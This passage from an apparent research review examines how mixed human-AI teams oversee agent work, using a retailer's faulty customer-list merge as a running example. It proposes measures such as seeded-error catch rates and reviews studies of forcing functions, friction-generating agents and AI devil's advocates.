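This gives about 80 points after six months and 67 after a year, on the way down to 50. If the agent also doubles what the analysts can produce with a given amount of shared knowledge, their output jumps from 100 to 200 and then sinks back towards 100. The whole decline comes from the assumption that the agent halves what they learn from each other. If they went on learning 2 points a week, output would stay at 200.

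A separate theoretical model, based on incentives, reaches a similar conclusion. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) assume that people who work something out for themselves add a little to what their community knows. AI advice can improve people's decisions today while giving them less reason to work things out, and if the advice is accurate enough, general knowledge can collapse. The agreement between the two models is weaker support than it looks, because both assume that AI displaces an activity that used to produce common knowledge.

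### Whether an AI can keep the shared record

An agent that displaces conversation might make up for it by writing things down. It can log every rule it applies, summarise every meeting and answer questions about both at any hour, which few colleagues would do. If so, the assumption behind both models could be wrong, and a mixed team might have more common ground than an all-human one.

Lindley and colleagues at Microsoft Research studied three teams that kept different kinds of shared records. A small scientific team stored its notes, data definitions and earlier work in a repository that both people and agents could use, which helped colleagues who were rarely in the same place keep up with each other. The team also used "question loops", in which an agent asks structured questions one at a time before the work begins. One question drew three different answers from three team members.

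That is the "duplicates removed" problem, found before anyone acted on it. It supports the fourth premise, since a question exposed a difference that the team could then settle, and it shows that an agent can add questions to a team's work as well as remove them. Members said they left these sessions with a common language and a clearer idea of where the work stood, which is evidence only that they felt they understood one another. The same limit applies to the evidence for XSynth, another system that Lindley and colleagues describe. XSynth turns each person's view of a project into a diagram and combines the diagrams, and ten design teams reported stronger shared mental models after using it.

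The records had weaknesses too. The scientists didn't always check the repository for updates, and it didn't highlight what had changed. Much of the discussion that led them to agree never went into it, so a colleague who took over a piece of analysis could see what the agent had done but often not why. On a machine learning team, whose records were scattered across chats, slides and code, people believed they shared an objective but had subtly different ideas of what counted as success. Agents made this worse by producing more than any one person could follow. The third team, the researchers' own, had collected 186 meeting transcripts, and some of the written goals its agents consulted first were out of date.

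Lindley and colleagues conclude that access to shared information wasn't enough in any of the three cases. They had no comparison teams, so their cases show how records can fail but not how often, or whether the teams would have done better without the records.

Clark and Brennan's account suggests one reason why records don't guarantee shared understanding. A log entry presents information, but it doesn't show that anyone has understood it. The note "Matched on name only" could stay in the agent's log for months without becoming common ground. The entry "1,400 duplicates removed" is worse, because an analyst can understand every word and still keep her mistaken idea of what a duplicate is.

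Having people talk first and an AI write the record afterwards doesn't guarantee a good result either. Sankaran and Banerjee summarise a field experiment by Farach and colleagues with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. Some worked in pairs, discussed the task aloud and then had Copilot draft a document from the transcript. This method was associated with scores about 5 points lower on a 22-point scale. The cause is uncertain because session times and dropout rates differed and the grading was sensitive to length. A weak document also doesn't prove that its writers understood less.

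An AI-kept record may help a team because it tells someone the matching rule, or because everyone then knows that everyone knows it. A fair test would need to separate these two benefits. Keysar (1997), in *Unconfounding Common Ground*, argues that to show an effect of common ground itself, researchers must hold the information constant and vary only whether it is common knowledge. Researchers testing AI-kept records could give both analysts in every team the rule, but tell only half of the teams that both have it. To test the fourth premise in full, they would also have to follow the teams to a later error, which none of the studies in this section did.

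For the customer list, the information alone might be enough. If the agent wrote "kept one row per name, even where addresses differed" in its note, a single analyst who read it could save the 300 customers. Whether the knowledge is common matters when each analyst assumes the other has read the note.

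## How to measure oversight quality in a mixed team

If the retailer wants to know whether its analysts would catch the next bad merge, it needs to measure oversight quality, meaning how well the team finds and corrects real errors in the agent's work at an acceptable cost. It can't judge this from how well the team gets along or how confident its members feel.

### What researchers have proposed so far

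Oversight quality has no standard measure. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and they list how to evaluate it among the open questions. Harm matters most, but it takes a long time to measure, and a lack of harm doesn't prove that oversight is good. A retailer could go a year without a damaging mailing because its analysts were watchful or because it was lucky.

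Other proposals focus on the review process. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring detection, the quality of people's interventions, time, mental load and recovery, because an approval button shows none of these. *VITAL* (2026), which covers AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that can fail and so needs testing.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software security, has the most specific list of measures. It proposes planting faults in some of the work, including matched work without faults, and tracking how many faults reviewers catch over time. It also compares how often reviewers override the machine with how often the machine is wrong. If the retailer's agent gets 5% of merges wrong, analysts who have approved 100 in a row have almost certainly missed an error.

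Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) used planted errors with 55 programming students in *To Tab or Not to Tab*. Their code-completion tool, Clover, was designed to sometimes suggest a wrong line, such as one that counted down when the program needed to count up. Students who accepted the line failed an "attention check".

These proposals mostly concern one person reviewing a machine's output. To measure what teammates say to each other about an agent's work, researchers have to adapt the coding schemes used to study collaborative learning.

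### Seven measures

The table separates published measures from adaptations. The adaptations recombine published parts and have no track record in mixed teams.

| Measure | Formula | Data source | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge rate | People's challenges to consequential agent claims ÷ consequential agent claims | Coded chat, agent's log | Adapted from Yan and colleagues' codes |
| Quick-consensus share | Agent proposals accepted with no reason, test or change ÷ agent proposals | Coded chat | Adapted from Yan and colleagues' codes |
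| Follow-through share | Challenges followed by evidence and then a revision or a defence ÷ challenges | Coded chat, file history | Adapted from Yan and colleagues' codes |
| Revealing-check share | Checks able to reveal the error ÷ all checks of that work | Chat, test logs, a known error | Adapted from Dissanayake and colleagues |
| Error ledger | Number of errors each member introduced, caught and fixed | All messages, file history | Published by Luthra and colleagues |
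| Catch rate and false-alarm rate | Seeded errors caught ÷ seeded errors shown; sound outputs challenged ÷ sound outputs shown | Seeded errors and matched sound work | Published in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* and, for catches, by Hutchison and colleagues |
| Explain-and-predict score | Members who can explain a decision and say what would break it ÷ members asked | Short separate interviews | New proposal |

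*Seven measures of oversight quality.*

A claim is consequential if, were it false, the team would act differently or someone would be harmed. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rates the stakes of whole tasks by how hard the result is to undo, who outside will see it and how much damage an error could do. Coders could apply the same criteria to individual claims. They would count "I removed 1,400 duplicates" as consequential, but not "the file is in the shared folder".

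The challenge rate counts challenges per claim rather than per message because agents can post as many messages as they like. Suppose people challenge 4 of 8 consequential claims in a 40-message chat. If the agent then adds 40 progress updates, challenges per message drop from 10% to 5%, although people are just as watchful as before. The challenge rate can miss an agent's most important decision because the agent may never state it as a claim. The retailer's agent, for example, never announced its matching rule, so coders also need the agent's log.

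The quick-consensus share can mislead because agreeing at once with a good proposal is efficient. *Is That Clear?* (2026) has a similar measure, which records whether people chose to use an AI response unchanged. Of its 540 recorded responses, 360 violated a constraint and 180 did not, so readers can compare how readily people accepted flawed and sound work. The quick-consensus share also needs to be compared between flawed and sound proposals.

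Shao and colleagues measured something close to oversight quality in 249,834 conversations with Claude. People mainly used the output unmodified in 21% of the lowest-stakes tasks but only 13% of the highest-stakes ones, which fits the idea that people scrutinize output more when the stakes are higher. However, a language model assigned the labels. For each kind of label, the researchers revised the model's instructions, starting from 56% accuracy, until it matched their own coding of ten sampled conversations. Because they used those same ten conversations to make the revisions, the perfect agreement is weak evidence that the other labels are accurate.

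The follow-through share is the proportion of challenges after which someone produces evidence, such as a row of data, a rule or a test result, and the work is either changed or defended with reasons. It misses evidence that appears in another channel, and it counts a convincing but wrong defence the same as a correct one.

A check can reveal an error if its result would look wrong to a competent person when the error is present and right when it is absent. Counting the merged rows can't reveal the error, because the total looks plausible either way. Coders can judge this only after they know what the error was, and hindsight may make a reasonable check look foolish. The share of revealing checks also falls when a team adds sensible checks for other problems, so it is worth reporting separately whether the team made any check that could reveal the error.

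An error ledger has one row for each error, with links to the messages that show who did what. In Luthra and colleagues' X-ray sessions, between 59% and 68% of corrections involved at least two participants, which a tally of individual catches would hide. But the ledger omits errors that the team didn't notice, so an empty ledger doesn't mean there were none.

Catch rates avoid this problem because researchers know how many errors they planted, but a catch rate is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate. Students in the Clover study passed an attention check if they rejected or ignored an incorrect line, so a student who ignored every suggestion would have passed. Students ignored an average of 36 suggestions each and accepted about 18, so some may have passed the check without reading the line.

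For the explain-and-predict score, an interviewer asks each analyst separately why the agent deleted a particular row and what kind of customer would make its rule fail. In a joint interview, the analyst who knew could answer for both. The predictions are easy to score because the interviewer can run the agent on the suggested case. The closest published exercise is in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), where people picked the most critical step in an AI's plan and reasoned about what might change or fail. Its logs recorded how people engaged with the exercise, whereas this score depends on whether their answers are right. The score will underrate people who understand a rule but explain it badly. The questions may also teach the analysts something, so the interview should come after their last piece of work.

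### Two smooth conversations

Two hypothetical teams each have two analysts and the same agent. The agent makes four consequential claims: that it combined both mailing lists in full, removed 1,400 duplicates, left out everyone who had opted out of mail, and found that every address was complete. Only the claim about duplicates is false. The agent also proposes sorting the letters by postcode and, later, sending the file to the printer. Both teams' conversations are short and friendly.

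| Moment | Careful team | Careless team |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting proposal | Agrees at once | Agrees at once |
| Claim about duplicates | Objects that two customers can share a name, and asks to see ten deleted rows beside the rows kept | Objects that 1,400 sounds high, since last year's lists had about 1,000 |
| Agent's answer | Shows the ten pairs, two of which have different addresses | Shows a search in which no name appears twice |
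| What the team does next | Has the agent match on address too, which restores 300 customers | Thanks the agent and drops the objection |
| Last check | Compares ten more deleted rows with the rows kept | Confirms that there are 8,900 rows and the columns line up |
| Printing proposal | Agrees, because all ten pairs match | Agrees, because the total and columns look right |

*Summaries of two invented conversations.*

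For scoring, the false claim counts as a seeded error and the other three claims as sound work.

| Measure | Careful team | Careless team |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge rate | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Quick-consensus share | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Follow-through share | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Revealing-check share | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Error ledger | Agent introduced it, analyst caught it, agent fixed it | Empty |
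| Catch rate | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| False-alarm rate | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Explain-and-predict score | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

*Scores for the two conversations, assuming that everyone on each team followed the discussion.*

The first three measures depend only on the form of the talk, and they come out identical. The careless team was right to be suspicious, since the lists contained only 1,100 real duplicates. But it accepted a search that could not have exposed the error, because the error leaves no name appearing twice.

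The example is deliberately a hard case for these measures. A team that had typed "fine" to everything would have scored 0 of 4 on challenges and 2 of 2 on quick consensus, so the talk alone would have revealed its lack of scrutiny. But coders can't tell from the talk whether a challenge addresses a real error unless they know what was wrong with the work. The ledger does separate the two teams, but a manager who saw only the empty ledger might conclude that the agent had made no mistakes.

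### Whether agent claims lead to evidence

Network analysis could test whether agents' claims are linked to challenges and evidence across many conversations. Ordered network analysis suits this best because it can show what follows a claim. Coders would need to distinguish people's messages from agents' messages, and evidence that could reveal an error from evidence that could not.

In both teams' networks, the path would start with an agent claim and then a human challenge. The careful team's path would continue to revealing evidence and then revision, while the careless team's would continue to other evidence and then quick consensus. If both kinds of evidence had the same code, the paths would differ only in the last step.

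Researchers would then compare cases where teams caught a seeded error with cases where they missed it. If the third premise is right, the links from claims to challenges and revealing evidence should be stronger where teams caught the error. If they are no stronger, people may be finding errors by reading silently. To check whether a difference could be due to chance, researchers should shuffle the "caught" and "missed" labels within each team many times and see how often the shuffled data produce a difference at least as large as the real one.

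The link from evidence to revision needs more careful interpretation. Teams revise work after they find something wrong with it, so this link will be stronger in cases where the team caught the error, whether or not questioning helped.

### Beating the stopwatch

Any measure of talk has a cheap competitor in the time people spend. In Dissanayake and colleagues' programming study, longer task time went with much higher odds of fixing a silent error, with an odds ratio of 5.32 (the plausible range was 2.50 to 11.35). Software can record time without anyone reading a message. A talk measure is therefore worth having only if it predicts the detection of seeded errors among teams that spent equally long on the work. Researchers could test this with a model such as

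log-odds of a catch = *a* + *b* × log(time) + *c* × talk measure + error difficulty + team skill

The model should include difficulty because some of the planted errors were much harder to spot than others, and skill because beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%. The measure passes if *c* clearly differs from zero in the expected direction and including the measure improves predictions for teams not used to fit the model.

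Researchers testing whether a team's talk predicts its error catches should measure talk on some pieces of work and predict catches on others. A team that catches an error will usually challenge the agent, produce evidence, request a revision and spend longer on the task. Talk from that same case would therefore predict the catch very well, but only because the catch produced the talk. Researchers should also stop timing when someone first recognises the error, since repairs take time too.

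Existing results suggest that few measures will pass. Nepal and colleagues tested 32 associations between how a career-advice agent behaved over the whole programme and how people felt about their plans afterwards, and only one held up. People whom the agent more often asked to decide ended up with more doubts, even after the researchers accounted for time on task and messages written. In *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025), people who scored higher on a critical-thinking questionnaire used a wider range of methods to verify AI statements. The result was statistically significant, but the score explained only 3% of the variation, too little to identify the people who will miss errors.

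Hutchison and colleagues found a much stronger relationship. Students who accepted a larger share of all suggestions by pressing the tab key also failed more attention checks (a correlation of .73), partly because each wrong line accepted with tab counted towards both figures. Failing the checks was only weakly related to the average time students took to act on a suggestion (−.26), and barely related to how well the finished program worked (−.17). Students could still repair a wrong line later, so even a direct measure of missed errors may not predict the quality of the final work.

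### A randomised comparison

Researchers could test whether a smooth agent lowers the catch rate by randomly assigning teams to three arms. Each team would have two participants and a third member who gives them drafts to use. In human-only teams, the third member would be a person following a script. In smooth-AI teams, it would be a fast, agreeable agent. In challenging-AI teams, the same agent would also ask what might be wrong with a draft. The closest precedent is Yan and colleagues' randomised comparison of all-human, supportive and contrarian groups, but they hid the AI and seeded no errors. In this design, participants would know whether the third member was a person or an AI, as they would at work.

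Every arm would receive the same drafts, some sound and some with a seeded error. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, test AI models as teammates using a technique that would help here. Their scripted teammate chooses each line from a fixed set, depending on whether the last message complied, challenged or hedged, so it can respond to what a team says without adding unplanned information.

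Wu and colleagues also score a model only on tasks that it can solve alone, so that a failure reflects poor teamwork rather than a lack of ability. For human teams, researchers could first show each flawed draft to a separate group of volunteers and tell them where to look. If most of them still can't see what is wrong, that draft tests knowledge more than scrutiny, and researchers should leave it out.

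The challenging agent must question sound and faulty drafts equally often, or its questions will reveal which drafts contain errors. Researchers must also count its challenges, because an instruction to challenge people may have no effect. In Nepal and colleagues' study, a career-advice agent running on GPT-4o, now an old model, challenged people in 1.2% of turns when its instructions called for gently challenging questions and in 1.1% when they didn't mention challenging.

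Suppose that human-only teams catch 40% of the seeded errors, about as many as the programmers did, and smooth-AI teams catch 30%. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (.40 × .60 + .30 × .70) ÷ (.40 − .30)² ≈ 353 seeded errors

The programming study's 71 cases, split into two arms, would reliably detect only a fall from 40% to about 12%.

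Even 353 is too few if each team sees several errors, because a careful team tends to catch more of them. To allow for this, researchers multiply *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC. Here *m* is the number of errors per team, and the ICC (intraclass correlation) is the share of the variation in catches that comes from differences between teams.

| Seeded errors per team | Seeded errors needed per arm | Teams needed per arm |
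|---|---|---|
| 1 | 353 | 353 |
| 5 | 494 | 99 |
| 10 | 671 | 68 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 52 |
| 40 | 1,729 | 44 |

*Sample sizes for detecting a fall from 40% to 30%, assuming an intraclass correlation of .10. Team numbers are rounded up.*

Giving each team more errors has diminishing returns. With this correlation, the requirement stays at 36 teams or more, however many errors each team gets. Comparing all three arms with one another, and correcting for three tests, raises the requirement by about a third.

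Realistic error rates require many more reviews. If one draft in ten is faulty, a team has to review 100 drafts to encounter ten errors, so a study with 68 teams in each of three arms needs 20,400 reviews. If half of the drafts are faulty, 4,080 reviews are enough, but people who encounter errors that often will probably be more alert than they are at work.

Even then, the experiment would measure only the share of errors that each kind of team catches, not the number that reach customers.

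### Objections to measuring oversight from talk

Silent reading leaves no transcript, and time without typing is a poor substitute because the person may be reading or doing something else. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked. Eye tracking was also inconclusive, because differences in gaze between caught and missed errors were inconsistent when the researchers compared the same person's two tasks.

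A quiet transcript should not be treated as evidence of neglect, because a reader may check work without commenting. Catch rates are much less affected by this problem, since they count a silent reader's corrections too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests that reviewers record a judgement before they see the machine's recommendation. An analyst could similarly write a short private verdict before seeing her colleague's, which would leave a record of her silent work.

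People may also change their behaviour to score well on the metric. If the retailer rewards challenges, analysts can easily raise more by questioning sound work, which will increase the false-alarm rate. Catching seeded errors is harder to fake, but people who know about them may start hunting for the tests. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for checking AI judgement in science, compares a neutral condition with one that explicitly asks for an audit. The same comparison would be useful for human teams. If the analysts catch 40% of errors normally and 80% when asked to look for them, they have the skill but don't usually apply it. If the second figure is 45%, they probably don't know how to find these errors, and urging them to be more careful won't help much.

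Seeded errors may not resemble the ones that agents make. Dhanorkar and colleagues criticize much of the research on overseeing AI for relying on controlled studies that use proxy measures and mostly artificial verification tasks. The retailer could reduce the problem by seeding past errors that its agent made and customers later found. It would have to remove every seeded error before the mailing went out, including those that nobody caught.

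A team could also estimate how many natural errors its analysts miss. Suppose two analysts check the same work independently, and one finds 12 errors while the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The first analyst found 6 of the second's 10, or 60%, so her 12 errors are probably about 60% of a total of 20. Together they found 16 and missed about 4. If they tend to overlook the same things, as colleagues with similar training often do, the number missed is higher.

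Recording a team's conversations also affects its privacy. Nepal and colleagues searched their transcripts for direct identifiers and quoted conversations only in paraphrase. The only verbatim text they shared outside the research team was de-identified copies sent to language models for coding. Shao and colleagues went further by having Anthropic run the analysis and receiving only statistics and descriptions for groups of conversations. This protects people well, but as Shao and colleagues acknowledge, it rules out studying how individual conversations unfold. The follow-through share can't be measured without doing that, and averages offer little protection to a team of two anyway.

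Consent is harder to obtain at work than in a study. Hutchison and colleagues didn't tell students about the wrong suggestions in advance, because that would have defeated the purpose. An ethics board approved the deception, and students who declined to take part could earn the same credit another way. But an employee whose manager wants to record the chat may not feel free to refuse. The retailer could tell employees that it sometimes plants errors, without saying when, and keep the results out of performance reviews. If people still feel watched, they may raise their doubts in private messages or in person, and the transcript will then show less questioning even if they question the AI as often as before.

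## Adding friction on purpose

If the retailer found that its analysts miss too many errors, it could restore some of the friction the agent removed. Ideally it would keep the two-minute merge and still have somebody notice the second David Smith. The added friction has to make people examine something they would otherwise accept, and cost the retailer less than the errors it catches would.

### Making people think before they accept

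The simplest design interrupts every user at every decision. A cognitive forcing function is a step, such as a checklist or a doctor's "diagnostic time-out", that breaks up quick, habitual decisions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such functions online with 199 people. For each photographed meal, participants picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations, but in a quarter of cases it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates.

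Some participants saw the suggestion at once. In the forcing designs, others had to click to see it, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer before seeing it and then revise that answer.

| Outcome | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
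| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

*Average results for choosing which ingredient to remove.*

Forcing more than tripled the success rate on the questions the AI got wrong, and people kept the overall benefit of having an AI. They still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. The three forcing designs did about equally well.

Forcing may have made people slightly less accurate when the AI was right, since it helped so much on a quarter of the questions yet barely changed the overall score. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the ingredient roughly 72% of the time with immediate suggestions and 67% with forcing, though the difference could easily be chance. If these estimates are right, forcing gains 19 points when the AI is wrong and loses 5 when it is right, so it would reduce the number of correct answers whenever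 the AI is wrong less than about 21% of the time. For a more reliable agent, forcing makes sense only if missing an error does more harm than doubting a correct answer, which is true of the customer list but not of everything an agent produces.

Forcing also helps some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, participants who enjoy effortful thinking got both the ingredient and the best substitute right 11% of the time with forcing, up from 2%. Other participants went from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both groups got much better at finding the ingredient, but people also found the forcing designs more complex.

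Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making psychiatric judgements about the risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* found that asking people to identify the assumptions behind an AI's plan reduced overreliance without adding to their mental load. Its 214 participants reviewed the AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, and three of the plans contained a seeded error. Asking what would happen if a key step changed helped less, though participants considered it more helpful. Using both prompts together may have been counterproductive.

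An assumptions prompt would suit the customer list well, because asking "What does this step assume about two rows with the same name?" points almost directly at the error. But in the experiment, people chose from assumptions that GPT-4o wrote. An agent that assumes names are unique might not list that assumption.

### Training an agent to notice disagreement

A more selective design would interrupt only when something in the conversation warrants it. Nath and colleagues train a language model to do this. The model first describes the frictive state, meaning who believes what and where the evidence conflicts. It then writes an intervention that prompts people to re-examine a belief, without necessarily taking a side. Suppose one analyst has written that a name is enough to identify a customer, and the other has mentioned two David Smiths at different addresses. The model might write, "What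 happens in the merged file when two customers have the same name?"

Let *x* be the conversation so far, φ the description of the frictive state and *f* the intervention. *S* is the model that writes the description, *F* is the model that writes the intervention, and *R* is the model they both start from. The training objective is

min over *S*, max over *F*: E[ P(*f* ≻ φ | *x*) − β KL(*F* ‖ *R*) + β KL(*S* ‖ *R*) ]

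E means the average over many conversations. P(*f* ≻ φ | *x*) is the probability that an expert would rather insert the intervention than leave the frictive state as it is. *F* learns to raise this probability, while *S* learns to find the conflicts that are hardest to improve on, which pushes *F* to write interventions that address them. KL measures how far a model's probabilities have moved from those of *R*, and β sets how much weight that distance gets. The two KL terms have opposite signs because *F* maximises the total and *S* minimises it, so each term discourages its own model from moving away from *R*.

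Training two competing models is awkward, so Nath and colleagues derive a simpler loss for a single model, *M*. Each training example has a better intervention and a worse one. The loss is

(1 − β(Δ + Δ′))²

where

Δ = log[*M*(better | φ, *x*) ÷ *R*(better | φ, *x*)] − log[*M*(worse | φ, *x*) ÷ *R*(worse | φ, *x*)]

Δ measures how much training has shifted the model towards the better intervention when it is given the description of the conflict. Δ′ is the same quantity without the description. If β is 10, the loss reaches zero when Δ + Δ′ is 0.1, for example when training has made the better intervention about 5% more likely relative to the worse one both with and without the description. Because the loss is squared, it also penalises a sum above 0.1.

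The training data started from two collections of human conversations. In DeliData, 500 groups tried to work out which of four cards to turn over to test a rule, such as "every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other". In the Weights Task, ten groups of three worked out the weights of coloured blocks. DeliData groups made about 34 remarks each, of which about 3.5, or roughly one in ten, were probing. Nath and colleagues nevertheless describe natural friction in these data as very sparse.

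To get enough examples, the researchers had GPT-4o describe frictive states, write candidate interventions and score them. They also replaced cards with equivalent ones and simulated new block-weighing conversations, bringing the total to about 125,000 pairs. Two people judged 50 pairs from each task, and agreed with each other almost perfectly on the card task (a kappa of .92) and moderately on the block task (.58). Their agreement shows that people can recognise a better intervention, but doesn't establish that they agreed with GPT-4o.

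Nath and colleagues compared their method with three common ways of training a model on preferences. PPO trains a separate model to score responses and rewards high scores, while DPO and IPO learn directly from pairs of responses. All the methods used the same small Llama 3 model. GPT-4o compared each method's interventions with those of a model trained only to imitate good examples.

| Training method | Card task | Blocks, real conversations | Blocks, simulated conversations |
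|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 69% | 76% | 74% |
| IPO | 70% | 82% | 83% |
| DPO | 71% | 89% | 83% |
| Friction framework | 76% | 91% | 92% |

*How often GPT-4o preferred each method's interventions to those of the imitation model.*

The framework came first on all three, although its lead over DPO on real conversations is within the margin of error. Both terms of the loss seem to matter. The full version won 80% of direct comparisons with IPO on the card task, while versions with only one term won about 54%. But GPT-4o wrote the training examples and judged the results in the table, and the scoring model behind the direct comparisons was trained on GPT-4o's preferences. No team responded to any of these interventions, so the results measure only how good the questions look as text.

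The framework may also miss silent errors, because it looks for conflicting beliefs. Before the mailing, neither analyst had expressed any belief about names, so an agent waiting for a disagreement might have had nothing to respond to.

### When collaborators ignore the question

People can also brush a good question aside or take it to mean something else. Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2025), in *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*, argue that standard training overlooks this, because it treats an intervention as if it always had its intended effect. They model the team's actual response as

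P(*a* | *s*) = Σ *I*(*a*′ | *s*) × *C*(*a* | *s*, *a*′)

Here *s* is the conversation, *I* is the probability that the agent makes intervention *a*′, and *C* is the probability that its collaborators turn this intervention into action *a*. The sum covers every intervention the agent might make. Suppose an agent asks about shared names 80% of the time. If the analysts check the names after a quarter of those questions and never otherwise, the team checks names 20% of the time. The paper proves that DPO and IPO find the best policy only for the case in which collaborators change nothing.

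Each collaborator in the experiment was simulated by a separate copy of GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model. The collaborators held 50 ten-turn conversations for each task. In a second condition, they had instructions to acknowledge each intervention but not to use its suggestions.

| Agent's training | Correct card solutions: normal | Correct card solutions: told not to use suggestions | Shared facts about blocks: normal | Shared facts about blocks: told not to use suggestions |
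|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating single interventions | 36% | 28% | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Imitating whole conversations | 37% | 47% | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| PPO | 41% | 38% | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| IPO | 35% | 39% | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| DPO | 42% | 43% | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Friction framework | 49% | 53% | 4.6 | 7.8 |

*Results with simulated collaborators. The number of shared facts includes a penalty for errors.*

The friction agent's groups solved the card task most often in both conditions. On the blocks task, they came third under normal conditions, although only 7% of what they agreed on was wrong, compared with 17% for DPO. When the collaborators were told not to use the suggestions, the friction agent's groups came first by a wide margin.

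That last result is strange, because if the collaborators had really ignored the agent, its training should have made little difference. Nath and colleagues suggest that repeatedly acknowledging and rephrasing the interventions helped the collaborators settle on shared beliefs. GPT-4o-mini may also have failed to follow the instruction. Either way, we can infer little from this result about a colleague who sees a message and scrolls past it.

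The reported precision is doubtful too. Fifty conversations that each end in a right or wrong answer would give a standard error of about 7 points, as large as the friction agent's lead over DPO in the normal card task. The paper reports 1 point, probably by counting many answers from the same conversation as independent. More importantly, no group worked without an agent, so the experiment can compare ways of training one but can't show that any of the interventions were better than none.

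### Devil's advocates, assigned and sincere

Better evidence comes from experiments with people. In 2024, Chiang and colleagues studied groups making decisions with AI assistance and had a language model play devil's advocate, arguing against the view a group was about to adopt. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with 138 groups of three. Each group had to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so the group could identify the right one only by pooling its information.

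In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the chat without knowing the right answer or anyone's private information. After new messages, it scored from 0 to 100 how helpful it would be to summarise the discussion, nudge a quiet member, or argue for an alternative. It intervened only if the best score was above 70, and it discarded its message if somebody had posted in the meantime.

Without the AI, 15 of 46 groups (33%) chose correctly, compared with 26 of 46 (57%) when the AI wrote to the whole group and the same number when it wrote privately to each member. The groups exchanged a similar number of messages in all conditions, and participants reported no extra mental load. In this study, at least, people seem to have gained accuracy without losing much smoothness.

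The AI's groups also sent nearly 60% more messages endorsing a choice, so treating agreement as a sign of weak scrutiny would have led to the wrong conclusion. But the experiment counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate, so some of the gain may come from persuading the third member to join two who were already right.

We can't tell how much the devil's advocate contributed, because nearly every participant also saw a summary. The task also differs from overseeing an agent, because the group's members already had all the facts they needed, whereas the analysts would have had to go and look at the deleted rows.

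An AI devil's advocate may also be less convincing than a person who sincerely disagrees. In a 2001 experiment, Nemeth and colleagues found that sincere dissent stimulated people's thinking better than dissent from an assigned devil's advocate. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025), which proposes an AI-mediated devil's advocate, cites this work. An AI instructed to disagree is an assigned dissenter, so its teammates can discount its objections. The contrarian agents in Yan and colleagues' study avoided this problem only because most participants thought they were people.

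One design combines the two kinds of dissent. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), a group member who disagrees with the majority can privately send counterarguments to an AI, which includes them in its own messages. A junior analyst could question her manager's matching rule this way without starting an argument about status, but her colleagues wouldn't know that anyone believed the objection.

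Even an AI without such a private channel may make it easier to disagree. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior participant felt less isolated with an AI devil's advocate in the group because "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another junior doubted it was worth the energy if the group would reach the same decision anyway.

### Five weeks with a challenger

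People's reactions to an agent can also change as they get used to it. In Nixon and colleagues' classroom study, the challenging version of Alex questioned early agreement, while the supportive version drew in quiet members. The 48 students chatted for about ten minutes a week for five weeks, and the main analysis covers four of the five sessions because a technical fault affected the other. The software controlled when Alex spoke and limited it to roughly 30% of the turns.

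Students consistently found the challenger more helpful, but teams with the supportive agent ended with higher perceived collaboration, measured as the average of three questions about whether members combined ideas, built on each other's ideas and addressed disagreements. A difference in trend this large would be unlikely if the two roles had the same effect (p = .015). Students' spoken reflections followed the same pattern, as positive emotional language rose in the supportive agent's teams until it exceeded the level in the challenger's teams.

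A company that chose between these agents by helpfulness ratings would pick the challenger, while one that waited and asked about teamwork might pick the supportive agent. The study did not test error detection, so neither measure shows whether the challenger's what-if questions made its teams better or worse at catching errors, or made no difference.

Students rated Alex more helpful in sessions where it wrote more, and their trust in AI before the study did not predict their ratings. If office workers judge a friction agent the same way, they may undervalue one that speaks up only when it has a good reason.

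### A protocol that made the work worse

The strongest warning against adding structure comes from the Gap experiment, in which pairs who had to talk before using Copilot scored lower. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) gave 194 pairs of employees 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for adopting AI in their part of the company. Half of the pairs could use Copilot however they liked, while the others had to discuss the plan on a video call first. In principle, the conversation should have brought out disagreements before the AI produced anything.

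Pairs that had to talk first scored an average of 10.7 out of 22, compared with 15.6 for the rest. Only 71 of these 97 pairs handed in a document, compared with 93 of the other 97. The employees didn't report a worse experience, so a company that relied on a satisfaction survey would have missed both problems.

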